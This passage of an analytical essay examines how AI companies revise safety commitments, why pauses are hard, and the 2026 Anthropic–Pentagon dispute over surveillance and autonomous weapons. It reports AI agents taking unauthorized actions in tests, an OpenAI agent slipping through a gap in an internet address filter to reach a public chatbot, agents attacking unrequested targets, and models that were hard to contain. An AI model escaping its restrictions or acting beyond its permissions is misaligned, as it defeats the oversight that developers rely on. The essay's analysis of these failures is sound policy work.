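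Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that every version had some language about doing so if others didn't follow similar rules. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the benefits he hoped for, such as pressure on companies to build safeguards, don't depend on an unbreakable promise. If he had known that people would treat the first version as sacred, he would have argued for a far less ambitious one. He wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad.

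He also didn't want to wait until the policy required a pause, because changing it then would have looked like a company abandoning its rules as soon as they became inconvenient, and because the old requirements were distorting the staff's work every day.

Much of this is persuasive. If companies can never loosen a rule that turns out badly, they will write vaguer rules. The revision also took about a year of effort, so it wasn't casual. But if a company reconsiders a commitment on its merits each time, the commitment can't solve the problem of time inconsistency. The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example could also defend every new levee on its merits. If a promise lasts only as long as the company agrees with it, outsiders learn what the company intends now, which is useful but gives them much less to rely on.

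Karnofsky believed that such a policy would not make any frontier company stop for long on its own. Events later in 2026 are only weak evidence against him. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, partly under its own framework, and Anthropic later delayed a training run though no rule required it to. Both were far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might take.

Williams and Freund had mixed views of version 3.0. They disliked it at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old commitment, such a release would at least have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A real pause would also have been a stronger signal of serious danger than an admission of high risk in a Risk Report. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing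 anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little to the overall risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which they thought was best. They had never considered a pause likely, so they thought the company had lost less than it seemed to, and they valued the new information about models used only inside the company.

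Their preference for honesty seems right, but it doesn't justify everything Anthropic removed. Williams and Freund themselves suggest fairly undemanding commitments it could have made, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Both would have limited the company's future choices without depending on what competitors do or requiring it to stop for years.

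### How other companies revise their policies

Other companies besides Anthropic have also loosened their commitments. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven that had published more than one. Of the 710 commitments in the comparison, 537 were already in the earlier version of a pair. Companies made meaningful changes to 306 of these, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

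Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" would count, but rewording a sentence at the same strength would not. Zhu classed a change as weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. This rule slightly biases the result toward weakening, but the share was still 70% when Zhu excluded these mixed cases.

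How new commitments are counted makes a bigger difference. The 75% figure excludes them because they have no earlier version to compare with. If all of them counted as strengthening, only about 48% of material changes would be in the weaker direction. Meta alone added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision. So companies weakened many existing promises while making many new ones, and the count doesn't show whether the new ones made up for the losses. It gives the same weight to Anthropic's commitment to pause and to Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of the promised six.

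The companies' own explanations are a poor guide to these changes. Eight of the twelve pairs came with some explanation, and those eight contain 392 material changes, including additions. Zhu found that the companies clearly identified 36% of these changes, mentioned the general subject of another 34% without saying what had changed or in which direction, and didn't mention the remaining 30%. Zhu calls the last two groups, 64% in total, "silent", although a careful reader would have had a hint of the changes whose subject was mentioned.

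One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research had referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but this one no longer included a number. Meta made a larger change and was more open about it, stating in its list of changes that it may now release a model that poses a high risk if there are sufficient safeguards. It had previously said it would not release such a model.

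Zhu also reports that companies were silent about 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings, counting partial mentions as silence. The apparent evidence of concealment depends on that way of counting. Companies completely left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu doesn't claim to know anyone's motives, and suggests that the people who write these explanations may be more interested in what they have added.

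AI models did most of the data coding. A version of Claude produced the first set of judgments. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. More Claude models repeated the work as a check, and Zhu examined the cases where they disagreed. No other person coded the data independently. Using Claude is awkward because Anthropic makes it and is also the company with the most changes in the study, but Zhu has published the material so that others can check it.

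The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether a company had announced the change clearly or only partially. As Zhu corrected the coding, the share of changes that companies never mentioned fell from 53% to 30%, while the 64% figure barely moved from its earlier 67%. The direction of change is therefore the most reliable finding, and the 30% figure deserves the most caution. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the share of weakened commitments from 75% to 67%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one company.

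xAI, which develops the Grok models, published no explanation for any of its four revisions. One of them removed a numerical limit on dishonesty. In the version of December 2025, xAI would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty in AI models. This was a lax standard, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have passed, but anyone with the test could have checked it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general judgment about whether each risk was acceptable, with some margin for safety. In the December version xAI had also said that it planned to add more thresholds tied to other tests.

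## How competition and dependence settle a question left open

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that if a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Competition makes stopping harder over time, but so do money, customers and the habits of a company's staff, which all build up while the question of whether to stop is still open.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent and hasn't settled whether it may work overnight unsupervised. The company allows this for now and promises to decide once it has evidence about accidents. Within a few months a rival offers the same feature, so withdrawing it would drive customers to the rival. The company signs long contracts for computing power based on the traffic it expects from overnight work. Customers reorganize their teams around finding finished code in the morning. The staff who review the agent's odd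 behavior have cleared dozens of harmless cases, and the next one looks routine. By the time the evidence comes in, nobody has decided that unsupervised work is acceptable, but stopping it would now mean losing customers, paying for idle computers and overruling the company's own reviewers.

These pressures can each be weak and together still make waiting the worse choice. In the earlier worked example, waiting beat restricting immediately only if the chance of detecting a danger times the chance of still being able to act (r) was above about 0.417. If detection is 90% likely and each of the four pressures independently leaves a 90% chance that the company can still act, r is about 0.66 and the product is about 0.59, so waiting is still better. If each leaves an 80% chance, r is about 0.41 and the product is about 0.37, so the company should have restricted the feature at the start.

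### Increasing returns

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In his simplest example, people with identical tastes choose between technologies A and B, one person at a time.

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
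|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person picks A because it yields 10 and B yields only 4. This makes A slightly better for the next person, who also picks it, and nobody ever tries B. Each person chooses sensibly, but they end up with the worse technology, because after 50 adoptions A yields 15, while B would have yielded 19 if the same people had chosen it.

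The cost of changing course also grows. Suppose a government pays each newcomer just enough to choose B, until B can attract people without help. This would cost about 63 at the start, about 207 after 50 people have adopted A, and about 435 after 100.

In Arthur's main model, people from two groups with opposite tastes arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Arthur proved that one technology must eventually get so far ahead that even people who would prefer the other adopt it, and that which one wins depends on the order in which people happen to arrive. Other economists doubt how often people get stuck with something worse. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined the most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that its rival was any better.

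AI has some increasing returns, since revenue from a popular model helps fund the next one and programmers write tools for it. But many customers can switch models fairly easily, so lock-in to any one model looks weak. The users in Arthur's model choose between rival technologies, whereas many postponed safety decisions involve adding a protection to a technology people already use. Anthropic added its weapons filters to products that already had customers, which was hard work but didn't require anyone to abandon the product. Arthur's model is more useful for explaining why it would be hard to replace a whole way of building AI, for example with one that was slower but easier to inspect.

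### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes paid more attention to the organizations that build a technology. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, he argued that a large technical system gains momentum as it acquires equipment, trained staff, investors and institutions with a stake in it. Society can shape a young system fairly easily, but a mature system has more influence on society than the reverse.

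Hughes had introduced the idea in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure and greatly expanded production during the First World War. Afterward, its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and began making methanol and then gasoline from coal. When oil became cheap, gasoline from coal couldn't compete. By then BASF was part of the chemical group IG Farben, which had invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 the group made an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for its gasoline. Hughes thought momentum helped explain that agreement.

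A project can therefore outlast its original reason, because it still has people and machines that would otherwise be idle. An AI company with a large research staff and rented data centers could be in a similar position, and it may also have shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and OpenAI was heading toward a stock market listing, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

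Still, power stations last for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months and must keep deciding whether to invest. They can also reassign staff quickly. After its agents took unauthorized actions during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Hughes didn't think momentum was irresistible either. He cited American carmakers, who changed direction in the 1970s under pressure from oil shortages and environmental rules.

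### Normalization of deviance

Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how people inside an organization can get used to an exception. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. In 1981 engineers found such damage, studied it, concluded that there was still enough margin for safety, and continued the flights. The O-rings were damaged again on later flights, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers gradually accepted more damage. In January 1986 the seals failed after a launch on an unusually cold morning, and seven astronauts died.

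Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. She also found that each decision looked reasonable in light of the previous one. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or reckless, so replacing the people in charge wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

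AI companies could easily fall into the same habit. Before it made changes in August 2026, for example, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover all the training runs in which models used tools. A gap like that can seem normal as long as nothing goes wrong.

The comparison is imperfect because the shuttle flew with much the same joints each time, so past flights were some evidence about the next one. A new AI model may behave quite differently from its predecessor, which makes a good safety record less informative but may also keep people alert. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and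 had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

These employees clearly haven't grown used to the danger, but doubts among staff are a safeguard only if they can change the decision. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them.

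### American companies and Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing dependence on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Startups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

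Customers can often switch models fairly easily, but switching is harder for a company that has customized one. The company may have trained the model further on its own data, then tested and adjusted its products around the model's behavior. It would have to repeat much of this work with a replacement. If the government ordered certain models removed across the whole economy, companies would also have to find out which of their suppliers used them.

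Nobody has tried this on such a scale, so "years" is a prediction by politicians who also want to build up American open models. It is also unclear how dangerous the Chinese models are. A company can run one entirely on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off or automatically see the company's data. But the developer also can't recall it if someone discovers a serious flaw.

American industry has come to rely on Chinese models without anyone deciding that it should. Each company compared prices and performance, and had little reason to consider how its choice would affect the country's ability to stop relying on them later. The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This seems like a reasonable way to postpone the larger question, because it limits dependence where a forced removal would do the most damage and leaves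 other companies free to use the models in the meantime.

### The stops of 2026

AI companies can still stop some of their work despite these pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the second half of 2026.

| Stop | What the company stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some cybersecurity tests | Its agents had taken unauthorized actions |
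| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run until August 28 | The Hugging Face break-in, and Astra's cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around its internet restrictions |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

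OpenAI's August pause was the first time it had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume, and gave priority to safety research. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold. Early in August, it had said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). So OpenAI had apparently already decided to release the model, and the pause gave it time to work out how to do so safely.

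The September pause was broader. During a training task, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that its models couldn't access the live internet and that its monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that this "exposed a gap in our controls". OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to its other most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI resumed on October 1, after 11 days, with no internet access for frontier training.

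StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The delay didn't follow an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

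Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It also planned to set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replace some outside software with its own. But it continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

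### Stopping briefly, for long, or alone

People who say that AI companies can or can't stop may be making quite different claims. They may be talking about whether a company can stop briefly, whether it can sustain a long stop, or whether one company's stop would change the overall risk.

A short stop is clearly possible, even soon after a stock market debut. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, though the reassignment of so many staff suggests more was going on. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

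However, a short pause may not be enough. OpenAI's second pause came about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades from the first pause had proved insufficient.

These events are only weak evidence about whether a company can stop for long and stay competitive. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that models' time horizon on software tasks doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon of a rival's models would grow about 30% in six weeks and about tenfold in a year. A company might close the six-week gap fairly quickly, but it would have much more trouble closing the one-year gap.

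The cost also depends on what the company stops. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. If Anthropic paused training for a long time, it would probably lose customers gradually as rivals improved, whereas halting sales would cut off its income at once.

In a reply to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a hypothetical scenario on the forum LessWrong, one writer imagines that a badly handled pause would leave Anthropic unable to pay for the computing power its safety research needs. The writer thinks the company could still pause competently. It would first have to exhaust every internal fix, then work hard to convince people that neither it nor anyone else could build AI safely. This is speculation, but a long pause would clearly need funding, and no company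 has published a plan to fund one.

A company that stops alone could survive a long pause but do little to change the overall risk. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues, and so does its competitors' work.

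But the estimate only measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect its weights and improve alignment, and 100 people working on that for six weeks would do about 12 years of work. If that work prevents a theft or makes the next model more trustworthy, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one company stops. But if the other four rush to take that company's customers, and each one's chance of causing an accident rises to 2.5%, the overall chance returns to about 9.6%.

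Anthropic and OpenAI both warn about something like this. Anthropic repeated its warning in June 2026 and added that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Around the start of December, OpenAI argued that a company holding back on its own can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed shared limits but left the exact threshold open. The argument is convenient for companies that want to continue, but both are also asking for rules that would bind them.

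### Slowing down or pausing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to use the time well, but that today's models give them far more to study.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and in the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

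Amodei believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is small by comparison, and a delay of two to three days is almost nothing. He expects most of the extra time to come from coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Without government support, companies would find some of this coordination legally difficult.

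In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei gives two reasons for not stopping AI development altogether, besides his belief that companies can build AI safely. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits. He also thinks a leading company can raise other companies' safety standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leader and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

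Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, put rough numbers on the case against stopping alone. Suppose the chance that things go well is 80% if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, 60% if a rival does, and 95% with a coordinated slowdown. If stopping alone would lead either to a rival taking over or to such a slowdown, Anthropic should do it only if the chance of the slowdown is above 57%.

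Most of this depends on the assumption that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, and objects that its racing to stay ahead makes others race too. If that pressure lowers the 80% to 70%, the stop needs only a 29% chance of leading to a coordinated slowdown. The figures are invented, but they suggest that people's views on stopping depend heavily on how much safer they think Anthropic makes the race.

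Lifland and the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. They think this would buy time and convince China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China's government was determined to race regardless, they think development should resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

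Their case rests partly on Lifland's view that the safety work will take many years, much longer than an American lead of 6 to 12 months. If the work takes only a year or two, Amodei's approach looks better, though he would probably still need a good deal of coordination to get that much time. Nobody knows how long it will take. The pause is also a gamble on how China would respond, but the risk is limited because the AI Futures Project would end the pause if diplomacy failed. A three-month pause might use up a quarter to a half of the American lead. A pause by one company alone would make much less sense, since its American rivals could use the time to overtake it.

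Both proposals leave a decision for later. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop, and the AI Futures Project doesn't give a precise test for when negotiations have failed. If the evidence stays ambiguous, development continues under Amodei's plan but stays paused under the AI Futures Project's plan until someone makes the case for resuming.

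## Military AI and the argument that systems are not yet reliable enough

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that always ruled out both uses, but the department now wanted the law to be the only limit.

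In the public statement quoted earlier, Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance on principle, which settles that question. He also refused to power fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, but this only postponed a decision. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models weren't reliable enough and the proper guardrails didn't exist. That objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable and someone built the guardrails.

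### What would remove each objection

Anthropic's reasons overlapped more than the public statement suggests. Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic also had the technical worry that Claude, when used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A better model would remove that worry.

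Greater reliability would not remove the main objection to using AI for surveillance. The US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei was concerned that AI can assemble this scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would do that better. If Congress banned this kind of surveillance, "any lawful use" would no longer include it, which could make the objection unnecessary.

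Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons had two parts, reliability and guardrails, which could be resolved at very different times. Reliability is mostly an engineering problem, while guardrails require institutions to decide who may switch a weapon on, who can stop it, and who answers for a mistake. A model could become far more accurate without anyone settling those questions. Quoting only "not reliable enough" therefore makes Anthropic's refusal seem closer to ending than it was.

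Anthropic also told the court that removing its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". So it's unclear whether the company would have agreed to autonomous weapons even if both conditions had been met.

Anthropic's refusal can be seen as a deferral that kept Claude out of autonomous weapons by default until the company agreed otherwise. But Anthropic gave no error rate, test or date that would reopen the question. Its offer of joint research on reliability, which the department didn't accept, came closest to a plan for revisiting the decision because it might have given both sides the same evidence.

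The statement also didn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions had been met. Anthropic knew the most about how its models fail. But the district court found that the company couldn't see the department's prompts or change a model once the department had it, and that its limits were purely contractual. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. So the department would have held most of the evidence from the field, while Anthropic could withhold permission.

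The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the limits, which he described as an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, the department had a reasonable complaint, because a phone call during an operation is a bad way to settle whether a weapon is reliable enough.

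### How reliable would be enough

Suppose engineers reduce how often a weapon picks the wrong target from once in every 100 attacks to once in 1,000. If the weapon is also cheap enough that an army makes 50 times as many attacks, then 1,000 attacks with 10 mistakes become 50,000 attacks with 50 mistakes. Anyone who sets a reliability standard has to say whether it applies to each attack or to the whole campaign.

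People who argue that military AI is not yet reliable enough also have to say what they are comparing it with. Soldiers make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or frightened. If a machine made fewer, more civilians would die if it were kept out of the war. Someone whose only objection is reliability should accept that argument, but someone who thinks a person must make every decision to kill should reject it, however good the machine becomes.

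Testing is hard even with an agreed limit on the error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, in conditions that resemble a real battle. An enemy who is trying to fool the system makes those conditions difficult to reproduce.

The result might not last long either. According to the district court, Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude the way it would update ordinary software, and must train a new model to replace it. Testers could use what they learned from the old model, but they couldn't assume the new one had the same weaknesses. Each time a model was replaced, someone would have to judge again whether the new version was reliable enough for the particular weapon it was used in.

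### The Pentagon's position

In a memo on January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services. He promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

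The case for this position is mainly about who should decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company over the company's views on war. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful military uses.

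This is a good argument against letting a company approve individual operations. It is weaker against a limit that both sides know about in advance, because a commander can plan around such a limit. Amodei had also accepted that the department makes military decisions, and had offered to help it move to another supplier.

The argument also includes no threshold for how reliable a weapon must be. The law of war partly addresses this by barring armed forces from using weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, but the department would usually judge whether its own weapons comply. "Any lawful use" therefore changes both who decides and the default. Claude couldn't power an autonomous weapon under the old terms until Anthropic was satisfied, but under the new terms it could unless someone showed that the use was illegal.

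### The designation and the two rulings

Anthropic deliberately missed the deadline. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The department formalized the decision on March 3, then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

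Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On August 27 the district court in California ruled for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memo. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, saying it was essential to national security. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

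On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate Anthropic after it refused the two uses. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function, whereas the law at issue in California concerns sabotage by an "adversary". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so good intentions made no difference.

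Anthropic had pointed out that it couldn't access a model once it was deployed. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. So replacing models, which makes their reliability hard to establish, also helped the government's case.

Both sides relied on the unpredictability of AI. Anthropic thought it was a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, where she and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this justified the department's concern. Katsas later wrote in the majority opinion that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

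A model may attack when it shouldn't, or refuse to work when soldiers depend on it. But Katsas's concern doesn't support putting the same model in charge of a weapon. If the department can't predict when a model will stop, it probably can't predict when one will fire at the wrong target. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so switching suppliers wouldn't solve the problem.

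Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In October, 17 former national security officials complained that the department hadn't faced the question either. They argued in a legal brief, quoted by Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop, that a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of the two uses. The officials, who included former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, weren't neutral, since they were supporting Anthropic's request for a new hearing. But the dispute had gone on for most of a year without producing a public standard for how reliable an autonomous weapon must be.

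The ruling also makes it more expensive for the next company to refuse. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss that a smaller company might not survive.

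On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

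### Where the work went

The department didn't wait for the courts before switching models. Michael said that by September 10 it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and that it expected to finish that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that users of Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and targeting, had already switched to models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said these users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. The change clearly didn't take years, though Michael had an obvious interest in describing it as a success.

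The department already had alternatives. In July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and each contract provided for a two-way exchange of information. The documents include OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents, and the government had blacked out much of what it released. Outsiders therefore can't fully compare what the suppliers agreed to.

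OpenAI published some of its terms when it announced its agreement at the end of February. It said it shared the objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons. But its contract allowed all lawful purposes and ruled out using AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit applied regardless of department policy, while OpenAI's depends on that policy, which doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

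OpenAI argued that it had better protection than a usage policy because it would run its models only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, and not on the weapons themselves. It also said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the department couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting them. These are practical barriers, and Anthropic had admitted that it couldn't enforce its own limits technologically. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Running models only in the cloud makes it harder to put one in a drone that has lost its connection, but it does less to prevent a model in a data center from choosing targets for a weapon that stays connected.

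Anthropic's refusal therefore left the question open for Claude, while the armed forces took it to other companies. If the department had been unable to replace Claude, the refusal might have forced it to decide what it wanted from autonomous weapons and how to test them. Michael says the department was wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that it now uses several. Using several is sensible purchasing, but it weakens any later refusal. If four suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a use, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time.

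Anthropic also lost most of its chance to influence the answer, because it no longer supplies the department and can't help design the tests or negotiate the guardrails it said were missing. In the terms of the earlier worked example, r, its ability to act later on what it learned, fell close to zero for the military's use of AI.

The refusal may still have been right, because a company that believes its product would kill people by mistake has good reason not to supply it, even if a rival will. The dispute also made the department's position public. Senators introduced several bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in the months that followed, though it's hard to know how many they would have introduced anyway.

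### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

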